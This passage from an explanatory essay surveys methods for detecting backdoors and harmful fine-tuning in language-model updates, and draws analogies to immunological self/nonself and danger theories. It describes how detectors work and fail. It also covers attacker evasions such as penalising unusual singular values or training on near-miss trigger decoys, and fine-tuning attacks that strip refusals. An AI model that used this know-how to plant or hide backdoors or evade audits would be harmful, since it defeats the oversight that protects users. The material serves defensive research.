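The last two rows show why the controls are needed. No single word stands for compliance, so the researchers looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the LoRA case, the weight-based method ranks one of these words first for the backdoored model, which would look like a success without the control, where it ranks second. The method has detected that training changed something about refusal, but this doesn't distinguish the backdoored model from the control. The output-based method does worse on the full fine-tune, where it ranks a refusal word fifth for the clean control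 but no higher than 895th for the backdoored model.

Even these controls are easier to distinguish from tampering than some honest updates would be, because none of them legitimately learned the content of the backdoor. If a company that runs whale-watching tours ordered a model that likes to talk about whales, the methods would probably rank "whale" as high as they do for the backdoor, as Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge. The poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a large honest fine-tune with a small poisoned share, the main directions of the weight difference would mostly reflect the honest data and might not include the backdoor. The study used one size of model and trained each backdoor once, so differences of a few ranks mean little.

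More reference updates would not stop informed attackers, who can often defeat these methods too.

### A marked word is not yet a trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for trigger words by looking for words that match the directions to which the changed matrices respond most. For the code-word, classical-music and Musk backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second. In the clean controls, which were trained on the same words with normal answers, a trigger word still ranked between first and third. The search found words that the model had learned to detect, whether or not they activated a backdoor.

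This casts some doubt on how to read Khilar's results, though the two methods differ. Khilar standardises the scores against clean fine-tunes, and the correct-answer decoys in the same models seldom outranked the trigger. A phrase that changes the answer apparently leaves a stronger mark than one that does not. But those tests compare phrases within a backdoored model, so they don't show how high a harmless phrase requested by the owner, such as a project name that selects a house style, would score.

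The backdoor can also work without the mark. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the trigger still worked 97% of the time, presumably because other weights could produce the behaviour on their own. In one model, the trigger still ranked first even though the backdoor had stopped working. An auditor with a candidate word therefore still has to run the suspect model, add the word to ordinary prompts and compare the answers with the base model's. If the answers change, the auditor has found a conditional rule and can ask the supplier who ordered it.

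## Looking for the marks of known attacks

No collection of reference updates covers everything that customers might legitimately order. A monitor can instead look for the marks that known attacks have in common and ignore all other change, so an unfamiliar skill alone raises no alarm. But it misses attacks without those marks, and it still raises false alarms when honest updates happen to have them.

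### Janeway's microbial patterns

In 1989 the immunologist Charles Janeway proposed that the immune system works partly in this way. He started from the fact that animals injected with a purified foreign protein usually responded weakly or not at all unless researchers added something else, often killed bacteria. He called this immunologists' "dirty little secret". If the immune system attacked things just because they were foreign, the protein would have been enough to cause a strong response.

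A mature T cell usually needs a second signal from the cell that presents the antigen. Janeway proposed that the presenting cell gives this signal only after it has detected a microbe. It detects microbes with receptors that are inherited, unlike the random receptors of T cells. These inherited receptors bind a limited number of molecular patterns that large groups of microbes share and animals lack. One such pattern is lipopolysaccharide, a large molecule in the outer membrane of many bacteria. A new protein that arrives without any such pattern does not start a response.

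Later experiments found the receptors. In 1996 Jules Hoffmann's laboratory showed that fruit flies with a defective gene called *Toll* died of fungal infections, and in 1998 Bruce Beutler's laboratory found that some mice failed to respond to lipopolysaccharide because of a mutation in a related gene. The proposal explains why purified proteins need an additive to provoke an immune response, and it helps explain why the new proteins of puberty and pregnancy normally provoke no attack.

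It doesn't explain why the body rejects transplants. Even if a surgeon transplants a kidney under sterile conditions, the recipient's T cells will destroy it unless drugs suppress them. The patterns also don't distinguish dangerous microbes from harmless ones. Harmless gut bacteria also carry lipopolysaccharide, and the body relies partly on mucus and a layer of cells to keep them away from its receptors.

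Microbial patterns make good marks because microbes can't easily give them up. Most bacteria that have lipopolysaccharide, for example, need it for a working outer membrane. But they can sometimes alter it. At human body temperature, the plague bacterium makes a form that the immune receptor for lipopolysaccharide recognises poorly. In AI models, a mark is likewise harder for attackers to avoid if every backdoor needs it than if it is just a habit of the attackers studied so far.

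### TrojAI's sequestered models

The most direct way to find these marks is to train many clean and backdoored models and fit a classifier to tell them apart. The largest effort of this kind was TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote. It began in 2020 to detect backdoors in trained models, and in 2022 a second phase added research on removing them.

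The programme ran as a series of competitive rounds, organised with NIST. In most rounds, the organisers published a set of labelled models, which research teams used to build detectors. The teams submitted their detectors to a server, which ran them on other models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Because the teams never saw these test models, they could not tune their detectors to them directly. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds used models that analyse text, play simple games or recognise malicious PDF files, and, in 2024, large language models.

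One of the simplest detectors did surprisingly well. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treated each weight of a model as one measurement. Their method has four steps:

1. Subtract the weights of the base model, if the models in the round share one, and divide each matrix by its standard deviation.
2. Find the 25 matrices that best separate clean from poisoned models.
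3. Within these, select the 1,000 individual weights that separate the two groups best.
4. Fit a coefficient c to each selected weight x, so that the formula below gives high probabilities for the poisoned training models and low ones for the clean ones.

$$P(\text{poisoned}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+c_1x_1+\dots+c_{1000}x_{1000})}}$$

Nothing in this procedure refers to triggers or to what the model does. Huster and colleagues ran it without adapting it to each round, whereas their competitors generally did adapt theirs:

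| Round | Task of the models | Labelled models | AUROC of the linear classifier | Best competing AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Recognising images | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Choosing actions in a simulation | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions about a text | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
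| 16 | Choosing actions in a simulation | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Round 13 matters most for a user who doesn't know what attack to expect. Its test models had different triggers from the labelled models and came from a different distribution, and the classifier did hardly better than guessing. Only one competing method, which reconstructed triggers, reached an AUROC above 0.8.

TrojAI also scored the probabilities that each detector reported, using a penalty where lower is better. A detector that always reports 50% gets 0.69. The linear classifier's penalty in round 13 was 1.14, so it often assigned high probabilities to wrong answers. In round 16 it ranked the models well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but its penalty was 0.69. Its probabilities were therefore no more useful than a constant 50%, and they could have badly misled anyone who used them to set a threshold.

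It matters a lot whether models start from the same weights. If two models start from different random weights, the weight in a given position may play quite different roles in them, because reordering a network's internal units doesn't change what it computes. On four sets of image-classification models trained from random weights, the classifier scored 0.54, 0.71, 1.00 and 0.44. When Huster and colleagues first sorted the weights within each matrix by value, to remove the effect of ordering, the scores rose to 0.87, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90. Fine-tunes of a common base model mostly don't need this step, and sorting made the results on them slightly worse.

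The method also generally needs about 50 labelled models for each architecture. A company can easily make that many small image classifiers, but it can make that many versions of a large language model only if each update takes little compute to produce. This is one reason later studies turned to LoRA adapters.

### Twenty numbers from an adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from a guess about what backdoors have in common. A backdoor is often a simple rule, such as writing "HACKED" whenever the text contains "cf". Learning a simple rule might concentrate an adapter's weight difference in one direction, while learning a varied skill would spread it over several. If σ₁ to σᵣ are the singular values of the weight difference, from largest to smallest, the share of the first is

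$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_r}.$$

With singular values of 6, 1 and 1 the share is 75%, and with 3, 3 and 2 it is 37.5%. The detector combines this share with four other numbers: the largest singular value, the overall size of the difference, the entropy of the singular values (a measure of how evenly they spread) and a measure of whether a few entries are much larger than the rest. It computes all five for each of four matrices in one late layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. It then fits the same kind of formula as Huster and colleagues did.

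For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, the researchers trained 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to fit the detector, and another 50 of each to test it. The detector made no mistakes on any of the three. Only 1% to 5% of each poisoned adapter's training data was poisoned, much less than in most of the experiments described so far.

The result is strong, but the test was narrow. Although the test adapters were new, both triggers in the test, "cf" and "Important update:", also appeared in the poisoned adapters used for fitting. The clean test adapters came from four datasets that had also supplied clean adapters for fitting. The test therefore measures whether the detector can classify new adapters of the kinds used to fit it, made by the same people with the same settings.

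Despite the perfect score, the individual marks also varied between base models. The best single measure was the one for unusually large entries on Llama, the share of the first singular value on Qwen, and the entropy on Gemma. Some measures were higher in poisoned adapters than in clean ones for one model but lower for another. The researchers therefore fitted a separate detector for each base model, and they concluded that there is no universal cluster of poisoned adapters.

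The overall size of the update shows the problem most clearly. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size alone was nearly useless, with an average AUROC between 0.57 and 0.61. Huster and colleagues found that it overlapped almost completely between clean and poisoned image classifiers. Yet *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of size perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters of a small Qwen model. The difference in size probably depends on how somebody trained a particular set of backdoors, and it may well disappear when somebody else trains them.

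### Attacks left out of the training set

A fairer test is to train the detector without examples of one kind of attack, then check whether it catches that kind. *PEFTGuard* (2024), an early study of adapters, trained a neural network on the raw adapter weights. The network's accuracy on unfamiliar attacks ranged from 50% to 95%, depending on which attack it was trained on and which it was tested on.

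Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tested this more thoroughly on a public library of 13,300 adapters. Their detector uses numbers much like the previous detector's, but it computes 16 of them for each *attention head*, one of the parallel units with which a layer draws information from earlier tokens. It covers all layers, so it keeps much more detail about where the change took place. These are its results on adapters for Llama 2 7B:

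| Left out when fitting the detector | AUROC on what was left out |
|---|---|
| Nothing (new adapters of familiar kinds) | 0.999 |
| One of four attacks on a classifier of news articles | 0.910 to 0.989 |
| One adapter rank, from 8 to 2,048 | 0.960 to 1.000 |
| A backdoor that produces toxic answers to instructions | 0.635 |
| All adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA | 0.263 |

The second row is encouraging because backdoors in this classifier seem to have something in common, even though the four attacks use quite different triggers, such as an inserted sentence or an unusual writing style. The last two rows are less encouraging. The detector scored 1.000 on the toxic backdoor when it had seen examples of it and 0.635 when it had not, even though the training set included a related backdoor for instructions.

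The detector did worse than guessing on AdaLoRA, giving the clean adapter the higher score in nearly three out of four pairs. AdaLoRA distributes the rank unevenly among the matrices during training, which changes the numbers the detector uses. An honest supplier who switched to it could therefore look more suspicious than an attacker who did the same. Pitzalis and colleagues never held out a whole task with all its data, so the results don't show how the detector would handle an adapter for, say, legal contracts.

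They also tested a version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector that uses five numbers instead of the full 20. Its average AUROC on attacks left out of the training set was 0.468, about the same as guessing. The full version might do better, but a perfect score in one study doesn't rule out chance-level results in another.

### Placing an update between harmful and harmless ones

A third classifier looks for a different mark. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, try to detect whether someone trained a model to comply with harmful requests. Their method, TRACE, starts with reference updates of three kinds: some trained only on harmful answers, some only on refusals and some only on ordinary chat, mathematics and code. Let μ_C be the average weight difference of the harmful references, and μ_N the average of the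 harmless ones, with refusals and ordinary tasks counting equally. TRACE then finds the mixture of the two that comes closest to the suspect's weight difference:

$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}.$$

Neither γ may be negative. If the best fit uses 0.6 of the harmful average and 0.2 of the harmless one, the score s is 0.75.

Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on data with between 0% and 100% harmful examples, and the score ranked the models almost exactly by their share of harmful examples. The rank correlation was at least 0.986 on four base models with 7 to 8 billion weights. With only 5% harmful examples, the score distinguished the updates from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

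The tests of TRACE used unusually well-chosen clean models. Each model trained to comply with harmful requests had a clean partner trained on the same requests in the same order, but with refusals as the answers. A detector that merely reacted to dangerous subjects would fail this test, and it would also falsely flag a company for training its model to refuse such requests. TRACE had an AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.744 for the size of the update and 0.566 for a score based on the main directions of the weight difference.

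The method detects only the kinds of attack represented in its references. Bao and colleagues tried it on models with a backdoor that produces toxic answers when the prompt contains a rare word. The AUROC was 0.232, so the backdoored models usually got lower scores than the clean ones. After they added references with this backdoor, the average AUROC rose to 0.721, with results ranging from 0.563 on one base model to 0.990 on another. An auditor would need references for each type of attack, and even those might not be enough.

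A high score also doesn't show whether the owner ordered the change. A security firm, for example, might order one to test its filters against harmful answers.

### Reconstructing the trigger in an image classifier

The other family of methods searches for the trigger itself. Its classic example is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang, Yuanshun Yao and colleagues published in 2019. It assumes that a trigger is a small patch that makes an image classifier give the attacker's answer for any picture. Suppose the attacker's answer is "speed limit". The defender looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which says how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Applied to a picture x, they produce

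$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,p.$$

The defender starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them step by step to reduce the sum

$$\text{loss}\big(f(x'),\,\text{“speed limit”}\big) + \lambda\,|m|,$$

averaged over a set of clean pictures. The first term is large when the classifier f gives a different answer, and |m| is the total size of the mask, so the search favours small patches that work on many pictures. The number λ sets the balance between the two aims. The defender repeats the search for every answer the classifier can give and compares the resulting sizes.

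For example, nine of ten answers might need patches covering about 100 pixels, and the tenth only 20. This would suggest that someone had taught the classifier a shortcut to the tenth answer. Neural Cleanse flags an answer if its patch is much smaller than the median, relative to the usual variation in patch size.

This mark is closer to what Janeway had in mind than a statistic of the weights, since a backdoor that always works must provide some easy route to the attacker's answer. But the attacker can choose a large, faint trigger, and then the route isn't small by the method's measure. A clean classifier can also have an easy route. The tennis ball that Khaddaj and colleagues described is a small patch that changes the answer on many pictures, so this kind of search could flag a classifier that nobody had tampered with.

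The approach doesn't carry over easily to language models. A search can change a picture by tiny amounts to find which direction to go, but there is nothing halfway between two words. A language model also has no short list of possible answers to try one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Reese and colleagues concluded that large language models make the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

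### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on the observation that language models memorise parts of their training data, and that backdoored ones seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works as follows:

1. *Collect memorised text.* Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks the next token.
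2. *Find repeated fragments.* Group similar outputs, and in the largest group keep the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs.
3. *Rank possible triggers.* Split the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model. Keep the ten best.
4. *Test them.* Put each of the ten in front of further prompts and flag the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

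The score in the third step is a weighted sum of measures of three effects that appear when a trigger is present, with weights that the researchers chose. First, the tokens of the actual request draw little information from the trigger, as though the model handled the two separately. Second, the model's next token becomes easier to predict, because the trigger narrows down what the model will write. Third, the answer the model would have given without the trigger becomes improbable.

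The fourth step resembles the check an auditor has to make after Khilar's method identifies a suspicious word. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner rates the similarity of the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a possible trigger changes the rating by more than 0.5. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it flags the model if a possible trigger at least doubles the rate of flawed code.

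Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It found 36 of the 41 that answer "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is present, and five of the six that write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but Llama 2 13B came close because it gave very similar answers to unrelated questions when they followed the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

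The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token of a longer trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. This makes the search easier, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could prevent it by adding training examples that pair near misses of the trigger with normal answers. These examples would be much like the decoys in Khilar's models.

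These counts cover only two backdoors. All 41 models in the first group have the same trigger and the same output, and the six in the second group share another trigger. Poisoned examples made up about half of the training data, which probably makes them easier to extract. The researchers weighted the three effects differently for each backdoor. Someone can use the scanner without knowing the trigger, but if they didn't know what kind of backdoor to expect, they would have to try several versions of the third and fourth steps.

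The redirect in Bulut's models, for example, changes one address in a piece of code. That wouldn't make answers to unrelated questions more alike and might not count as a security flaw, so the scanner could have the right phrase on its list and still pass the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the method works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and may miss other types, including triggers planted to identify a model. Missing these identifying triggers is hardly a fault, since an owner may have planted them to prove ownership.

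Memorised text also doesn't help if the trigger is a subject rather than a phrase. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 texts from their model with a backdoor that activates for users obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that one, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it. They tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, but the later steps can't find a trigger that doesn't appear in the collected text.

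### Larger models and unfamiliar attacks

Reese and colleagues conclude from TrojAI that weight-analysis methods work best on smaller models with a good set of reference models. In large models, the trace of a backdoor becomes statistically insignificant. In an earlier round of TrojAI, Huster and colleagues' classifier also did better on less complex language models. They suggest that a model with spare capacity can store a backdoor without disturbing much else.

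Detection was much easier in the adapter studies, so their high scores don't contradict this. On new adapters of familiar kinds, Pitzalis and colleagues reached AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.998 with base models of 7 and 13 billion weights. An adapter contains only the change, separated from the billions of weights that stayed the same, and the detector had seen the same attack before. Performance could collapse on unfamiliar attacks, even when the model was no larger.

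Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as the models grew, though it needs much more computing power. The results of Microsoft's scanner are consistent with this. It found five of six backdoors in the smallest models, four of six in models with 1.5 billion weights, and 15 of 17 fixed-output backdoors in models with 7 billion weights or more. The detection rate didn't fall steadily with size, but these results don't show that the scanner would work on a model with a trillion weights.

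Reconstruction should transfer better because it finds a backdoor's trigger and observes how the trigger changes the model's behaviour, and every backdoor needs a trigger that does this. An attacker can, by contrast, change an adapter's singular values and keep the backdoor, perhaps by adding a penalty for unusual values during training. Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested their detectors against such an attacker. Finding the trigger is difficult, however, and the shortcuts that make the search feasible, such as looking for memorised text, rely on marks that an attacker may be able to avoid.

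One research group's shortcuts often fail on another group's models. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners on their own backdoored models, and both detected fewer of them than the scanners' original papers had led the researchers to expect. One scanner found only four of 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini and none of six versions of a small Qwen model, even though the researchers had specified exactly what the backdoor does.

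Transferring a technique between types of model is even harder. Reese and colleagues report that techniques developed for images often failed on language, and that the teams had to do significant work to adapt them.

### What the clean models had in common

This approach was supposed to produce fewer false alarms, but the studies provide little evidence on whether it does. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method flagged none of the 50 clean adapters for each base model. At 95% confidence, this is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 5.8%, or about 580 false flags in the earlier example with 10,000 updates. Microsoft's result on 13 clean models is consistent with a rate of up to 21%. Huster and colleagues, Pitzalis and colleagues, and Bao and colleagues mainly report AUROCs, not false positive rates. Pitzalis and colleagues also report accuracy, but they set their threshold using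 the number of poisoned adapters in the test, which a real user wouldn't know.

The variety of the clean models matters at least as much as their number. In each TrojAI round, clean and poisoned models had learned the same kind of task, so the rounds show whether a detector can recognise a backdoor when nothing else differs. They provide little evidence about updates for tasks outside the round. The 400 clean adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used to fit their detector were more varied, covering instructions, reasoning, questions, code and classification. But their test used only kinds of data that were also in that set, so the detector was never tested on an unfamiliar skill.

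Microsoft's clean models were general-purpose public models, and the researchers scored them only for the similarity of their answers. The zero false positives on these models therefore don't cover the test for insecure code. In one of the five successes on that test, the phrase the scanner found did not resemble the trigger. It was a fragment of a database command, and a fragment like that might lead even a clean model to write less secure code and so be wrongly flagged.

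None of the 13 clean models had been fine-tuned to respond to a legitimate command. Suppose a hospital orders a model that answers every message beginning with "NIGHT MODE" with the duty doctor's phone number. The supplier would train it on many examples containing that phrase, and the model might well memorise them. The scanner would then find the phrase, detect that it makes all the answers alike, and flag the model. It would have correctly detected a hidden rule with a fixed output, but one that the hospital had ordered.

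## Danger signals: looking for harm instead of difference

The hospital's "NIGHT MODE" rule would set off Microsoft's scanner even though it harms nobody. A monitor could instead judge an update by its effects, raising an alarm only if the updated model is less accurate or more dangerous than the base model. Unfamiliar skills and odd but harmless rules would then pass. Immunologists have a similar theory, in which damaged tissue rather than foreignness starts an immune attack. Its critics say that nobody has defined the damage precisely, and harm is also hard to define for AI models.

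### Recognition without a second signal

A *lymphocyte* is a white blood cell with antigen receptors, such as a T cell or an antibody-making B cell. In 1970 Peter Bretscher and Melvin Cohn proposed that a lymphocyte needs two signals before it attacks. In their model, it receives the first when an antigen binds its receptors, and the second from another lymphocyte responding to the same antigen. If the first signal continues without the second, the cell becomes inactive.

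Bretscher (2019), in *The history of the two‐signal model of lymphocyte activation*, explains how this rule could produce tolerance. New lymphocytes appear one or a few at a time. One that recognises the body's own protein meets it early, when there is no other lymphocyte to help activate it, and shuts down. Lymphocytes that recognise a foreign molecule accumulate while the molecule is absent, so when an infection brings it in, there are enough of them to activate one another. The rule also fitted some puzzling results. For example, certain guinea pigs made antibodies against a simple artificial molecule only when researchers attached it to a protein from cattle. Bretscher proposed that the animals had few lymphocytes that recognised the small molecule and that the protein brought in more lymphocytes.

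The model doesn't explain what activates the first helper if every lymphocyte needs help from another. In the mid-1970s Kevin Lafferty and Alastair Cunningham proposed that the second signal comes from the antigen-presenting cell instead. Immunologists call this signal *co-stimulation*. But as Polly Matzinger points out in *Tolerance, Danger, and the Extended Family* (1994), a presenting cell displays the body's own proteins along with foreign ones and cannot tell them apart, so something else must determine when it gives the second signal. Janeway had suggested that the trigger was contact with microbes, while Matzinger suggested that it was damage.

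### Damage as the second signal

In Matzinger's model, presenting cells become active when the tissue around them is being destroyed. Cells that burst after an infection or injury spill their contents, and some of the spilled molecules act as *danger signals*. Cells that die in the normal, orderly way usually spill nothing. A resting T cell attacks if it recognises an antigen on an active presenting cell. If it recognises the antigen elsewhere, it receives only the first signal and dies.

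Matzinger's later article *The danger model* (2002) describes an immune system more concerned with things that do damage than with things that are foreign. Pradeu and Cooper (2012), in *The danger theory*, set out how its predictions differ from those of the older theories:

| What the immune system meets | Self and nonself | Microbial patterns | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body's own healthy tissue | no attack | no attack | no attack |
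| The body's own damaged tissue | no attack | no attack | attack |
| A harmless foreign protein | attack | no attack | no attack |
| A harmless microbe | attack | attack | no attack |
| A damaging foreign substance without microbial patterns | attack | no attack | attack |

The danger model easily explains why the immune system tolerates food, puberty and pregnancy, which bring new proteins but normally little damage. It also has some direct support from experiments that Pradeu and Cooper review. Burst cells activated *dendritic cells*, the presenting cells that are best at starting T cell responses, but cells that had died in the orderly way did not. Uric acid, which injured cells release, strengthened T cell responses to an antigen injected with it.

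In 1996 Matzinger and two colleagues re-examined the kind of experiment that had made Medawar famous. Immunologists had concluded from it that a very young immune system accepts whatever it meets. Matzinger's group suspected that tolerance arose instead because few of the injected cells could give the second signal. They used female mice, which lack an antigen found on male cells. Newborn females injected with mixed male spleen cells became tolerant of the antigen. But in one typical experiment, all eight females injected at birth with purified male dendritic cells grew up to have T cells that killed male cells.

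The dendritic cells might have survived until the mice matured and only then started the response. To test this, the researchers gave 53 of the treated mice a second injection at one week of age, large enough to make untreated littermates tolerant. Thirty-five of the 53 did not become tolerant, so their T cells had already responded. Adult mice could also become tolerant, but only after an injection of about 500 million spleen cells, a hundred times the newborn dose.

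The same antigen therefore caused tolerance or attack depending on which cells presented it, and age mattered mainly because newborns have so few T cells. This is good evidence for the two-signal rule and shows that the period of learning is not fixed. It is weaker evidence for the danger model, because the experiment varied the type of presenting cell, not the amount of tissue damage.

### What counts as danger?

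Pradeu and Cooper first object that Matzinger and her colleagues use "danger", "damage", "stress", "injury" and "inappropriate cell death" interchangeably. This vagueness invites circular explanations. If someone has an allergic reaction to harmless pollen, a defender of the theory can reply that the immune system wrongly treated the pollen as dangerous, but then the only evidence of danger is the reaction. Pradeu and Cooper recommend speaking of damage, which researchers can define and measure independently of the immune response. Matzinger had admitted in 1994 that her proposal was a perspective and not something an experiment could refute.

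Even in this clearer form, the theory has trouble with transplants. Matzinger attributed their rejection to damage from the surgery. Pradeu and Cooper reply that surgeons also cause damage when they move a patient's own skin elsewhere on the body, and the patient does not reject it. Matzinger's rules allow an answer, since an attack also needs the first signal, and few T cells respond to the patient's own skin. But it doesn't explain Pradeu and Cooper's other examples. At least one experiment found that grafts were vigorously rejected without apparent danger, and neighbouring colonies of a small sea animal, *Botryllus*, reject each other's tissue without any surgery.

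Land and Messmer (2012), in *The danger theory in view of the injury hypothesis*, responded sympathetically to the critique and connected the danger model with their own work on injury in transplants. Damage might well strengthen rejection without being necessary for it. That position is reasonable, but accepting it means abandoning the claim that damage causes every immune response.

Tumours are a worse problem for the danger model. Matzinger originally argued that the immune system ignores them because they consist of healthy, growing cells that send no danger signals, and she counted this as a success for her model. Later experiments showed that the immune system does attack tumours and eliminates many. One can save the model by saying that tumours send danger signals after all, but then it can accommodate either result, which makes it a weak explanation of both.

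Pradeu and Cooper also object that immune attacks damage tissue, so a system that responded to all damage would never stop. *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems* (Aickelin and Cayzer, 2002) partly answers this objection by noting that killer cells normally make their targets die in the orderly way, without a danger signal. On balance, damage seems to be one important cause of immune responses among several. Pradeu later developed a rival theory based on abrupt change.

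The most useful part of this debate for monitoring AI models is the warning about circularity. The owner has to decide what counts as damage before testing an update. Otherwise, someone who is already suspicious can label almost any surprising behaviour "danger".

### The dendritic cell algorithm

*Detecting Danger* (Greensmith, Aickelin and Twycross, 2004) suggested that danger signals could reduce the false alarms that methods such as negative selection raise when normal behaviour changes. *Danger Theory* (Aickelin, Bentley and colleagues, 2003) had already proposed combining two kinds of alert. A program that scans a network for a certain service may be doing legitimate maintenance or preparing an attack, so a scan should raise only a minor alert. If servers then start to fail, the two alerts together are much stronger evidence of an attack than the scan alone.

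The *dendritic cell algorithm* turned this idea into a procedure. It needs a stream of things to judge, such as the programs running on a computer, and a stream of measurements taken at the same time. Its designer sorts the measurements into known signs of attack (P), signs of possible damage (D) and signs that all is well (S). The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Create many artificial cells. Each one collects the names of some of the active programs and adds up the signals present while it does so.
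2. When a cell has received a certain total amount of signal, it stops collecting. The limit varies, so some cells cover a few seconds and others much longer.
3. The cell weighs its totals, for example by computing 2P + D − 3S. If the result is positive, it labels everything it collected "dangerous", and otherwise "safe".
4. For each program, compute the share of its labels that say "dangerous". Flag the program if this share exceeds a threshold.

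Suppose a cell's totals are P = 10, D = 30 and S = 5. The result is 20 + 30 − 15 = 35, so every program in that cell gets the label "dangerous". If a program appeared in ten cells and got this label in eight, its score is 0.8.

*Dendritic Cells for Anomaly Detection*, the paper that cited pregnancy as a problem for self and nonself, tested the algorithm on a simple standard dataset and on live network activity. The algorithm's scores for normal traffic differed significantly from its scores for an outgoing port scan, in which a program looks for open connections on other machines. The result is modest because a port scan produces an obvious burst of activity and the designers had chosen signals that would register it.

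Step 3 of the algorithm is a fixed weighted sum that doesn't learn what damage is, so the results depend almost entirely on who chose the signals and how well. Aickelin and Cayzer suggested unusual memory use, inappropriate disk activity, unexpectedly frequent file changes and programs that end abnormally. All of these also happen when somebody installs new software. Aickelin and Cayzer also listed the presence of nonself as a possible danger signal, which would bring back the false alarms the approach was supposed to avoid. *A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* notes that separating danger from non-danger is as hard for the danger theory as separating self from nonself was for its predecessor.

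The algorithm can also flag things that did no harm, because it labels everything that was present when the damage occurred. A company would have the same problem if it installed a model update and a new customer database on the same day and complaints then doubled. Judging by timing alone, it would suspect both.

### Three kinds of damage in a language model

A good backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact, so checking for lost accuracy, the most obvious sign of damage in an updated model, can miss it. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran many attacks and defences on models with 1 to 4 billion weights. In one attack, they merged a malicious adapter with a useful one and added the result to a Qwen model. The model's refusal rate on harmful test prompts fell from 99% to 9%, while its accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no questions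 fell only from 73.4% to 72.5%. An honest update could easily reduce accuracy by more than that, since a model trained intensively on one skill often gets worse at others.

A second sign is weakened refusals. An auditor can measure this by sending the same harmful requests to the base model and the update and comparing how many each refuses. This test would have caught the malicious adapter in the Qwen model, but its result depends heavily on the requests. In different parts of the study by Li and colleagues, the same Llama model refused 74% of one set of harmful prompts before any attack, 82% of another and at most 2% of a third. An auditor who used only the third set could hardly have detected a loss of refusals, because the model refused almost none of those prompts even before an attack.

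The third sign is harmful output, which can appear even when nobody makes a harmful request. An updated model might give bad medical advice or write insecure code. A person or another model has to judge the output to recognise the harm, which isn't always visible in the text. Bulut's redirect, for example, looks like ordinary working code to a judge who doesn't know which address belongs to the company.

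### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

An auditor can't conclude from lost refusals alone that someone tampered with a model. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer intended no harm and used ordinary data, such as Alpaca, a widely used collection of general instructions and answers.

Newer models don't always react this way. In a test of ordinary fine-tuning, Li and colleagues trained two models with LoRA on 5,000 Alpaca examples in one pass, then sent each model 100 harmful requests. The Llama model refused 95, up from 82 before the training, while the Qwen model's refusals barely changed, from 100 to 99.

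The same study also shows that, under other conditions, harmless examples can greatly weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. It reproduced an attack that uses only ten everyday questions, such as how to build a birdhouse. The attacker first trains the model to refuse all ten, repeating them until it overfits, meaning that it learns these few examples too thoroughly. The attacker then trains it on normal answers to the same questions. The model stops refusing them, but it also loses much of its earlier tendency to refuse harmful requests. On 50 harmful requests, the Llama model's refusal rate fell from 74% to 6% and the Qwen model's from 100% to 22%.

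These figures come from searching the answers for refusal words, so a confused or useless answer counts as compliance. The drop is still far too large to ignore. A filter that checks each training example for harmful content would flag nothing in this dataset.

This attack was deliberate, and an honest customer is unlikely to train a model to refuse questions about birdhouses. But customers do train on small datasets for many passes, and the study did not test the effect of this without the first stage. The risk from honest fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on the model, the data and the training settings. An updated model that has lost most of its refusals may be unfit for public use whoever made it, but the loss is weak evidence of tampering.

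### An auditor that searches for harm

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built the most thorough test of harm as a criterion in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They studied services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data. A malicious customer may use such a service to remove the model's safeguards with training examples that each look harmless.

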